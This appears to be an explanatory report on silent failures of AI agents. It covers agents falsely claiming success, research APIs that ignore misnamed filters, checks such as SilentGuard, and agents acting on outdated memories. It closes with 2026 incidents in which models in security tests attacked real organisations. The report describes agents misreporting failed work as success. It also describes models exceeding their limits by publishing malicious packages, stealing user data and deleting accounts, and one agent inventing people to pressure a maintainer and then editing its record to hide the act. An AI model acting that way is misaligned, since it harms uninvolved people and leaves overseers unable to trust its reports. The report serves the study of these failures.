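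The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. Written reasoning may make a given agent more likely to fail honestly, as Kaynar and colleagues found, but it doesn't guarantee it.

On telecom tasks, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the result independently, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks was of this type, and it differed from the others in many ways.

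Asking another language model to read the conversation was a poor safeguard. No combination of five models and several prompts scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the measure used earlier for alarms, where guessing scores 0.5. These judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83. If it flagged a tenth of the conversations for human review, it would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best language model. However, half of the classifier's flags would be wrong. It must also be trained on the vocabulary of each new field, and its score fell to about 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks.

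In a much smaller experiment, an independent developer ran a browser agent with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times each on each of four tasks. After each run, a program checked the web page against a condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. The agent falsely reported success in 91 of the 160 runs and never reported failure. Both models did the login task correctly every time, but on a counting task one falsely claimed success in 18 of its 20 runs and the other in all 20.

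In earlier runs of the login task, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked the link, which logged it out. In one such run, it then reported that the "Login" link on the page showed a successful login.

The developer tested few models on few tasks, and nobody else has repeated the work, so these results don't show how often agents misreport in general. The Llama results are also hard to check, because the provider has withdrawn that model from its service. Agents could report failure when the signs were obvious. When the developer deliberately ended the session halfway through the login task, Mistral Small reported this in 18 of 20 runs.

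In everyday use, people seem to discover many of these failures by reading the agent's output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a personal-assistant system that has run about 40 scheduled jobs since March 2026. Its 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks passed during most of the silent failures. A person looking at the system's output caught roughly 70% of these failures.

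## Scientific databases that ignore part of a query

Many public databases ignore any part of a request they don't recognise, so they return wrong results even while working as designed. An agent that searches such a database assumes that a successful reply answers its request. OpenDev's *Add guideline for invalid query parameters*, written for developers of cloud software, gives the example of a program that tries to fetch the records named "foo" but misspells the filter as "nmae=foo". A server that ignores the misspelled filter returns every record and marks the reply as a success.

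### Fifteen public research services

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested how 15 public research services, including databases of genes, proteins and scientific papers, respond to wrong filter names. Programs query these services through an API (application programming interface), which accepts requests in a fixed format. For each service, the researchers sent a search without a filter, the same search with the correct filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the 15 services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the result count for the unfiltered search with no warning.

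| Service | Correct count | Count with a misnamed filter | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | 4,225 | 2,921,148 | 691 |
| UniProtKB | 666 | 55,460 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 1,567 | 37,885 | 24 |
| GBIF | 11,681 | 31,660 | 2.7 |
| iNaturalist | 11,212 | 18,185 | 1.6 |

The smaller errors may be more dangerous. An expert might question a count of 2.9 million, but 18,185 looks just as reasonable as 11,212.

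Two other kinds of mistake produced silent faults. Three services ignored a correctly named filter when its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 services that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. In all, 11 of the 15 services had at least one silent fault. OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA rejected all three kinds of bad request with an error.

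These figures measure how services respond to agents' mistakes, not how often agents make them. With correct documentation for nine of these services, agents answered 92.1% of counting questions correctly without any protection.

### Why services ignore what they don't recognise

Many of these faults come from an assumption that was already false when the agent was tested, rather than from later drift in the service. A monitor that learns from past replies may therefore learn to treat faulty ones as normal.

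Ignoring unfamiliar input was long the recommended practice on the internet. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) quote earlier advice to "discard faulty input silently" when in doubt. This kept programs working together when their specifications were incomplete, but they argue that it also hides problems and makes them harder to fix later. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, still generally advises servers to ignore unknown search parameters, partly because software between the client and server may add its own. As a safeguard, HL7 requires servers to return the parameters they used and applications to check them where necessary. An agent could use this list to detect a dropped filter. OpenDev instead advises servers to reject the request and explain the error.

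Whether a bad request fails silently also depends on where the developers state the rules. An API often has a schema, a machine-readable description of its parameters that can include their permitted values. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested faulty requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. When the broken rule was in the schema, all 111 requests returned an error. When it appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed silently. An intermediary that checks requests against the schema produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the result shows that ordinary software can enforce a schema's rules, but it does not show that these vendors handle bad requests well. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs the intermediary.

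In one people-search service, the description of the "department" filter listed only one of the accepted terms, "executive", as an example. Twelve language models used the filter 88 times in realistic tasks and chose an unaccepted term every time. Once the schema listed the accepted terms, none of 89 attempts used an unaccepted one.

When agents received zero results because of such a mismatch, they tried again in only 11 of 94 runs and never found the right term. Agents looking for security staff tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service filed these people under "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12% it invented a figure.

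An agent can also silently change a request to fit the documented options. A car-sales service described its "condition" filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used cars in all 23 attempts. The service returned 21 plausible cars, and comparing its reply with the query the models sent would have revealed no error, because the query was wrong.

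### Information lost between the database and the agent

An agent often reaches a database through a wrapper, a small program that turns the database's API into a tool the agent can call. The API may offer less information than the database's website, and the wrapper may pass on less than the API returns.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. An AI agent compared the documentation, website, API and wrapper of each database, listed suspected failures and wrote queries to test them. The queries included no question about whether anything was missing, because the researchers wanted to know what an agent would report unprompted. A second agent ran the queries, and the first judged the results. Each suspected failure got four more queries if it appeared in the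 first run and two more if it didn't. Two of the researchers then repeated and checked the 198 test cases for 15 of the databases by hand.

They confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The other 14 arose in the database or in the agent's interpretation, or had no clear origin. Missing data was the most common problem. For example, the API of BV-BRC, a database of microbes, returns scores for how complete and how contaminated a genome is, but the wrapper leaves them out. An agent can then retrieve a poor-quality genome without any sign that it is poor. EMDB, a database of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000.

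Agents sometimes misread information they did receive. An agent using ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, mistook a score of 500 for a raw count. The score is −10·log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely a finding is to be a false positive, so 500 means a q of 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent generally reported visible problems, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete.

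Each test case targeted a suspected problem, so the 91 failures don't mean that 46% of ordinary queries fail. The audit also defines failure broadly enough to include website features that have no API equivalent, even though an agent might discover that the equivalent is missing and report it. The audit found some changes over time, such as Expression Atlas studies whose identifiers differ between the website and the API, but many of the failures involve fields or features that the API or wrapper apparently never offered.

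### Checking a count against two others

Detecting an inflated count takes more queries because the count alone doesn't show the error. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, which runs inside the harness and sends these queries itself.

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 records. Condition A matches 120 of them, and 30 of those also match condition B. Every record that matches A either matches B or doesn't, so with N for the number of matching records,

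N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

A working service returns 30 for "A and B", 90 for "A and not B" and 120 for A alone, so the first two counts add up to the third. A service that ignores B returns 120 for all three queries. The first two counts then add up to 240 instead of 120, so the harness can detect the error, but it can't determine that the correct count for "A and B" is 30.

SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition, because testing only one can miss a fault in another. Suppose the service ignores B and the harness tests only A. The service returns 120 for "B and A", 280 for "B and not A", and 400 for B alone. The first two add up to the third, so the test passes although 120 is wrong. Each condition takes two extra queries, so a search with three conditions takes six extra queries.

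When a request returns a list of records, the harness can check that every record meets the filter. If the API publishes its parameter names, the harness can reject any request that uses a different name. It can also change a filter's value and check whether the returned count changes. This last check caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the real services had ignored.

The count check works only if "B" and "not B" together cover every record. If a field is blank, a database may leave the record out of both counts, which would cause a false alarm. Estimated totals, or totals that change between queries, can also cause false alarms. The rule held for all 25 live queries tested, but that is a small sample.

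### Why a warning was not enough

Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 artificial records to test what agents do with this evidence. Seven openly available models answered 36 questions about how many records matched two or three conditions. The service could ignore a condition, treat "and" as "or", or fail in one of four other ways. Every fault returned a success code and repeated on every call. The table shows how often agents gave a wrong count, depending on what the harness did when the check failed.

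| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because no check ran | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warn the agent and permit "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

When agents were told to be cautious and that they could abstain, but were given no evidence from the check, 73.3% of their answers were wrong. Adding a second language model to judge each result without that evidence made little difference. Agents gave wrong answers 71.7% of the time when the harness passed on the judge's verdict as advice, and 70.8% when it blocked the results the judge rejected. When the judge also received the results of the extra queries, 71.2% of answers were wrong with advice, but only 6.1% with blocking. Preventing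 most of the wrong answers therefore required both evidence that a count was wrong and a harness that blocked rejected results.

The judge with evidence flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged. The agents had noticed the problem, as shown in tests with an earlier form of the warning, where their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning.

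The agents probably treated giving a number as part of the task. Each question asked for a count in a set format, and because the faults repeated, asking again couldn't produce the right one. An agent could report a number it had reason to doubt, or it could go beyond the instructions and give none. Permission to abstain made giving no number acceptable, and wrong answers fell by more than 50 percentage points. Naming other tools in the warning, without explicit permission to abstain, also reduced wrong answers, to 37.2%, mainly because more agents said they couldn't determine the count. This fits the earlier finding by Panthi and Abdelfattah that a warning helped only if it listed tools the agent could try.

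Training probably contributes to this habit. Dip and colleagues cite researchers who argue that models guess because training and scoring reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Agents may also give tool results too much weight. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), models could solve roughly nine in ten problems alone, but they adopted a corrupted tool result on about half of the problems they could solve. Neither explanation accounts for the large differences between models. Even when allowed to abstain, one model gave wrong answers 59% of the time.

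Withholding a failed count means the model doesn't decide whether to use it. When a count fails the check, SilentGuard repeats the request once. If the check fails again, the harness removes the number before the agent receives the reply. The harness then accepts only a count that has passed the check, and after rejecting two others, it answers that the count can't be determined. Removing the number matters because 8.8% of answers were wrong when the harness left the failed count visible but still refused to accept it. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept changing its query until some other count passed.

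Without protection, three more capable models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family also gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with a fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. A warning alone reduced Sol's rate to 11.3%, but the other two models still gave wrong answers more than half the time. When the models had to run the count check themselves, they gave few wrong answers but correctly answered only 20.4% of questions without a fault, down from 92.1%. With SilentGuard, at most 1.4% of any model's answers were wrong, and the three models correctly answered an average of 98.1% of questions without a fault.

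### The cost of withholding answers

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by abstaining. On questions with a fault, the seven open models gave correct answers in 16.4% of runs without SilentGuard and 2.4% with it. Most of this drop probably came from one type of fault, in which the service ignored the word "not". That fault can break the harness's own test queries even when the agent's count is right.

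If a quarter of questions involve a fault, SilentGuard answers 67% of all questions and gets 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unprotected agents answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. Out of 100 questions, SilentGuard reduces wrong answers from about 22 to 2 and right answers from about 68 to 64. A user who can look up the missing answers elsewhere would probably accept that trade-off.

SilentGuard misses any fault that keeps the counts consistent. For example, a service that matches only the start of a word counts records from "batch_10" under "batch_1" and leaves them out under "not batch_1", so the sums still agree. SilentGuard also caught only 2.8% of the wrong counts from a service built to alter its replies to pass the check. Detecting the rest would require an independent source.

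After fixing the design, the researchers wrote six new types of fault and tested the harness without a language model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from cases the check couldn't detect. An alternative version tried to repair each wrong count by calculating it another way. In 216 tests, it returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, compared with 41 correct and 53 wrong for SilentGuard. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so users would be more likely to trust them.

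SilentGuard's checks also lengthened a run with a fault from 9.2 seconds to 18.9. Sending every request twice works better than SilentGuard when a fault affects only one or two calls, but it can repeat a booking or payment and doesn't help when the service ignores the same filter every time.

### Results on real services

The researchers then deliberately changed one filter name in the documentation for nine of the real services and had agents use it to answer counting questions. The services ignored the wrong name. Without protection, the seven open models gave wrong counts 89.8% of the time. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3% and raised the rate of correct counts from 3.5% to 69.5%. Agents could recover here, unlike in the artificial catalogue, because the harness rejected the wrong name before sending the request and listed the permitted ones.

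The count check contributed little to this improvement, since checking parameter names alone left 21.0% of answers wrong. The name check can't detect a bad value in a valid filter, though. When iNaturalist's documentation gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with the name check alone. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 20.0% by testing whether changing the date changed the count, but agents then mostly abstained and answered correctly only 2.9% of the time.

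Most of the remaining errors in the main test came from NCBI, UniProt, Europe PMC and arXiv, where filters go inside a line of search text. A list of permitted parameters doesn't show how to write that text, so agents had to work it out themselves. The researchers later repeated the final queries behind 60 wrong answers from services that use search text. The count check would have caught eight of them. In 14 others, the agent had dropped the second condition from its query. In the remaining 38, it had written a different query from the one it needed, for example by using plain words in place of a named field. The counts for those 38 queries were consistent with each other, so the count check would not have flagged them.

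## Agents that act on outdated memories

Unlike an agent that queries a faulty database, an agent with a memory may not query anything, because it already has the answer in a note from an earlier session. Notes save the agent from having to search the user's apps and relearn how they fit together every time. But a note that was correct when the agent wrote it can be outdated by the time the agent uses it.

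Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, describe an assistant that repays a friend for dinner. The user gives it the friend's phone number. The assistant looks up the number in the contacts app, finds the matching email address on Venmo, sends the money and stores the address. Later, the number passes to a different contact. When the user makes the same request again, the assistant finds its note, skips the lookup and uses the old address. The payment succeeds but goes to the wrong person.

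The agent assumed that the number still led to the same account, which was no longer true. The contacts app would have given the right answer, unlike a tool that returns wrong results, but the agent never saw this evidence because it had no apparent reason to look for it.

### How much harm an unannounced change does

Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, music, email, messages and notes. It extends AppWorld, the set of everyday tasks that Engländer and colleagues used. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, attempts each task in six sessions and keeps its notes between them. In the stable version, the database stays the same. In the changed version, the researchers edit it after the third session so that the task has a different correct answer, or an action has a different correct target. The agent starts each session with only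 the task and the apps' documentation, so it gets no notice of the edit.

Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the tasks and from any improvement with practice. The measure is called difference-in-differences, or DiD:

DiD = (changed, after − changed, before) − (stable, after − stable, before)

Each term is a success rate, with "before" covering sessions 1 to 3 and "after" covering sessions 4 to 6. Suppose an agent's success falls from 80% to 20% in the changed version and rises from 80% to 85% in the stable one. Then

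DiD = (20 − 80) − (85 − 80) = −65 points.

The changed version alone would show a fall of 60 points and miss the five points that the agent would otherwise have gained.

The main results cover 700 of the tasks. For ordinary retrieval memory, which finds a matching note and adds it to the model's prompt, the DiD was −64.8 points. In sessions 4 to 6, agents with this memory succeeded 83.4% of the time in the stable version and 18.4% in the changed one. Agents without memory succeeded 72.4% and 68.9% of the time, respectively. Memory therefore raised the success rate by 11 points in the stable version and lowered it by about 50 points in the changed one.

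Agents with ordinary memory gave the old answer after the change in all 1,260 sessions where they had solved the question before it. On tasks that consisted of actions, these agents did something irreversible to the wrong target, such as paying the old recipient, in 143 of 849 sessions after the change, while agents without memory did so once.

Someone who only counted completed tasks could miss this danger. After the change, agents with ordinary memory completed more of the action tasks than agents without memory (43.3% versus 37.1%), because their notes still helped with the parts that hadn't changed.

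### Checking a note before using it

As a remedy, Ren and Zhang propose storing each answer with the facts it depends on, and checking those facts in the live system before using the answer. They call the stored facts a derivation certificate.

1. After the agent solves a task, the harness stores the answer, or the target of the action, with a short list of read-only queries and the values they returned. For the dinner payment, the list would record which contact and email address the phone number leads to.
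2. When a matching task arrives, the harness finds the note and tests whether the stored answer follows from the stored values. This catches corrupted notes before the harness queries anything.
3. The harness runs the queries again and compares the new values with the stored ones.
4. If every value matches, the harness submits a stored answer without calling the language model. For an action, it gives the agent the confirmed target, and the agent still has to carry out the action.
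5. If any value differs, the agent solves the task from scratch, and the harness stores a new note if the agent succeeds.

The table shows success in sessions 4 to 6. Cost combines queries, model calls and the amount of text processed. The last row shows a reference system that the researchers told exactly when a note had become outdated.

| Memory | Stable version | Changed version | Cost per success, changed version |
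|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 |
| Notes checked before use | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 |
| Perfect knowledge of changes | 80.7% | 71.9% | 127 |

Checking prevented almost all of the harm. After the change, agents that checked took one irreversible action on a wrong target, the same number as agents without memory. They succeeded only 1.7 points more often than agents without memory, so the clearer benefit was the 26% lower cost. Their success rate still fell from 80.7% to 70.6%, mostly because even an agent with perfect knowledge of the changes has to solve the changed task again, and agents often ran out of their 15 model calls.

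In the first session after the change, the checks rejected all 537 notes that the edits had made false. Ren and Zhang wrote the checks by hand for each family of tasks and confirmed beforehand that none would accept an outdated target, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The checks also kept all 3,271 notes tested after edits to unrelated records. A check that reacts to any change in the database would discard many good notes.

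For 87 further tasks, the language model had to write its own checks. Its success rate in the changed version was 55.9%, compared with 55.2% without memory and 36.8% with ordinary memory. The model's checks missed 3 of the 37 notes that had become false.

Other systems check their memories at different times. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gives the program that maintains the notes read-only access to the live environment, so it can test a note before saving or updating it. This keeps false notes out but doesn't prevent a saved note from becoming false later. *PreAct* (2026), which stores repeated computer tasks as small programs, checks the live screen before every action it replays.

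### When to trust, check or solve again

Checking isn't always worth its cost. Let p be the chance that a note is outdated and L the loss from acting on an outdated note. Using a note costs R, checking it costs V and solving the task afresh costs S. The expected costs are

- trusting the note: R + p·L
- checking it first: V + (1 − p)·R + p·S
- solving afresh: S

These formulas assume that the check catches every change that matters and that a fresh solution is correct.

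Suppose we measure effort and harm in the same units of loss. Using a note takes 1 unit, checking it takes 5, solving the task afresh takes 60, and one note in ten is outdated. An agent that checks each note, then uses it if it is current and solves the task afresh if it is not, loses 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.9 units on average. If the note holds a restaurant recommendation and a mistake does 50 units of harm, trusting the note loses 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 units on average, so the agent should use it without checking. If the note holds a payment address and a mistake does 1,000 units of harm, trusting it loses 101 units on average, so the agent should check. The two options are equal when a mistake does 109 units of harm.

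If the answer depends on hundreds of records, checking them might take 55 units of effort instead of 5. The total would then be 61.9, and the agent would do better to ignore its note and start again. Ren and Zhang found the same pattern in a simulation. Checking roughly halved the effort for questions that depended on a single fact, but did not reduce it for questions that depended on many.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) also makes the decision to act on a memory depend on the action involved, and it lets the agent decline. If the agent can't confirm an address and a mistake would be serious, it should decline instead of guessing. A check has no value if it couldn't change what the agent does next, even if it removes a lot of doubt.

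Ren and Zhang describe another system, VAIL, that attaches a live check to each record and runs it on every use, however much work the check takes. On 100 StaleWorld tasks, their imitation of this policy succeeded 71.0% of the time after the change, compared with 71.7% for their own method. Taking the work of checking into account made little difference because checking took less work than solving for all 691 tasks with hand-written checks, and far less for all but one.

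The effort of checking a memory matters much more when it takes time away from the agent's work. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) gave an agent 26 notes about a simulated world where paths close and prices change without warning. Without checks, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true, and on 6.3% of those that relied on a note that had become false. To check a note, the agent usually had to go somewhere and test it, taking steps it could have used for its tasks.

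Their method gives the most attention to notes in real doubt. If q is the chance that a note is outdated, ℓ the loss from using an outdated note and g the gain from using a good one, then the value of settling the question is

min{q·ℓ, (1 − q)·g}.

With ℓ and g both equal to 10, a check is worth 5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.2 when q is 0.02 or 0.98. At 0.02 the agent should use the note without checking, and at 0.98 it should stop using the note without checking. The method also accounts for how often the agent needs the note and how long a check's result will stay useful. When ordinary work happens to test a note, the agent updates its beliefs without a separate check.

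With at most 12 checking steps in every 100, this selective method succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps, compared with 61.9% for checking eagerly under the same limit and 51.1% for never checking. Without a limit, the eager agent spent 70.7% of its steps on checks and still did worse than the selective agent did with the limit.

A simpler approach is to let notes expire after a fixed time. Wu and colleagues found that rechecking on a schedule based on published estimates of how long facts last worked well until the world stopped matching those estimates, when success fell from 68.3% to 46.7%. Ren and Zhang tested expiry after two, three or four sessions in a longer experiment with changes at irregular times. After a change, the best of these succeeded 70.1% of the time, and a version of their method that also tells the agent which facts have changed succeeded 89.1% of the time. Short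 expiry times wasted work when nothing relevant had changed, while long ones left outdated notes in use.

### What the StaleWorld results depend on

Every edit in the changed version was designed to alter the stored answer or target, so the 65-point gap measures how much damage such a change does, not how often one occurs. The averages in the table imply that ordinary memory would beat having no memory until about 18% of tasks had changed, and that checked notes would overtake ordinary memory at about 5%. This comparison treats all failures as equal, though a payment to a stranger is usually worse than an unfinished task.

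Some checks also miss changes that make a stored answer wrong. To confirm which song in a large library has the most plays, the harness checks that the library contains the same songs and that the stored top three have the same play counts. If the tenth song overtakes all three, these checks still pass and the harness accepts the old answer. Ren and Zhang made changes of this kind in 18 tasks, and the short checks missed all 18. Checking every song caught all 18 but took about 28 queries on average instead of 9. They describe the test as adversarial, but ordinary listening can also move a song up the ranking.

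Ren and Zhang designed both the benchmark and the method, and they compared the method with simplified imitations of rival systems. Both language models they tested belong to the Qwen family. The simulation leaves out other users who might edit a record during a session, so it can't show what happens when a phone number is reassigned between the check and the payment.

Agents with ordinary memory still often failed after the change when notes from 56 tasks were put in one shared store and each request was reworded. This setup tested the objection that repeating the same task six times turns memory into a lookup table. The agents' success rate fell from 91.7% in the stable version to 25.6% in the changed one, where they acted on wrong targets 73 times. Agents that checked their notes succeeded 79.8% of the time after the change and never acted on a wrong target.

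### When the agent already has the newer fact

Most other work on outdated memory studies changes that do leave a trace in the agent's input. Ren and Zhang report that results on the WK-Drift benchmark also showed that outdated procedures can be worse than no memory, but there the agent is told about each change directly. In *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets only indirect evidence of a change. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, and the assistant has to infer that its note about cycling no longer applies.

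Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Its success depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as where the user lives, the model recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly. That fell to 30% if the question assumed the old fact was still true, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan that says the user rides every day. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

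Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that selects old notes to retire whenever new information arrives. It raised the success rate of a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. The system wouldn't help with the reassigned phone number, because no new information arrives to trigger a review.

Agents can also fail when they have the right information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) examined a test in which the agent always received the relevant evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of the 306 questions, and two language models used as judges both attributed 16 of those failures to using an outdated state. Human reviewers tended to identify this cause less often.

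*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) studied memories that hold both the old and the new version of a fact, such as a cyclist's former and current teams. For 53% of questions, a search by similarity ranked an outdated version first, since both versions match the cyclist's name equally well. Moving the newer of the top two results to the front put a current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version was still among the results, and when one model answered from them without dates, the reordering lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. When the results included the year of each fact, the same model was about 96% accurate with or without the reordering.

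One memory system in that study, Graphiti, had marked most of the outdated facts as no longer valid, but its standard search did not use these marks. The search ranked a current fact first for 34.7% of questions by default, and for 83.3% after Murshed changed it to use them.

Dates help only if they are right and the newer fact is in the memory. In StaleWorld, a date would have shown how old the note was but not whether the phone number had changed hands. A wrong date can also make errors more likely. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside the current fact from an authoritative source. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, never followed the outdated note when it had no misleading cues, but followed it every time when the researchers made it look newer than the current fact and added other misleading cues. Tests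 showed that the larger models could read the dates correctly, so they followed the false date rather than overlooking it.

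## Security tests that models wrongly took for simulations

An agent can be wrong about what kind of situation it is in, as well as about a single fact, such as one from an outdated note. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible.

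The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, and their instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the models' actions and written reasoning.

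### What each model did

The run by Claude Mythos 5 worries Anthropic most. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. When it met the site's protection against bots, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay. It then persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for its secure connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof of staging. Its reasoning about the date may have rested on an outdated assumption, since a model's training data ends before people start using the model.

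PyPI's automatic security removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Mythos 5 treated the installations as scripted events in the exercise. It then entered a real security company's database and was preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) working out whether the internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a public file store was missing and some replies seemed too fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet, assumed nearby machines were other competitors' targets, and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company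 out of scope and stopped.

After failing to find the flag, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It never took this target for a simulation and wrote that the website and its users were real, but it assumed that they were part of the exercise because it could reach them and the names matched. It downloaded user data, deleted an account and continued until it lost access. The model made the same mistake about the same company in four separate runs.

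In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, which would have signalled the failure, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times and, between attempts, broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. It raised the possibility that the machines were unrelated to the test in only 1% of its reasoning steps.

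Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the incidents at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated test and broken into systems at the company Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not detected the activity. The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which was discovered in August while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

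### Similar events at other organisations

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems during a test. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. It didn't explain the model's reasoning in its brief first statement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken a real company for a simulated one.

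Google's case also occurred during a test by Irregular, in May, and became public on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) carries a statement from Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering. She said that Gemini thought three websites were within the scope of its test and stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company's system. If so, Gemini noticed its mistake, but only after getting in.

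The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different kind of case in its own tests, where it had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic found no such concealment in its four incidents.

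The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI could not yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### How far the evidence should have moved a model

Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because the people running the test told it so. The odds of reality against simulation are 1 to 99. It then sees something 20 times likelier on the real internet than in a simulation, which changes the odds to 20 to 99. The probability that the internet is real is now

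20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17%.

A simulation is still more likely, but that isn't enough to justify an attack. By the same reasoning as for outdated notes, a check that would settle the question is worthwhile if the harm to real people would be more than about six times the burden of checking. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability that the situation is real to about 80%.

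Evidence that rules out ordinary simulations still makes it more likely that the environment is real, even though no observation can rule out a perfect copy of the internet. Suppose the original 99% consisted of 98.9% for an ordinary simulation and 0.1% for a perfect copy, with the remaining 1% for reality. Ruling out the ordinary simulation raises the probability of reality to about 91%, because reality was ten times as likely as the perfect copy. The internal research model would have favoured the copy only if it had considered a replica of the whole internet more likely than a configuration mistake from the start.

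Even a low probability that a target is real can be a reason to stop. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run up to the point where the model was registering with PyPI, and asked how likely it was that the target was real. In one replay, the model's estimate was 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence. At 5%, checking is worthwhile if the potential harm is more than 20 times the burden of checking, and at 1%, if it is more than 100 times. Publishing malware for strangers to install could easily do that much harm.

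### Tests of whether models can tell the difference

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly called the evidence real after only 1% of its actions, treated the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and otherwise ignored the question. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was deliberately investigating.

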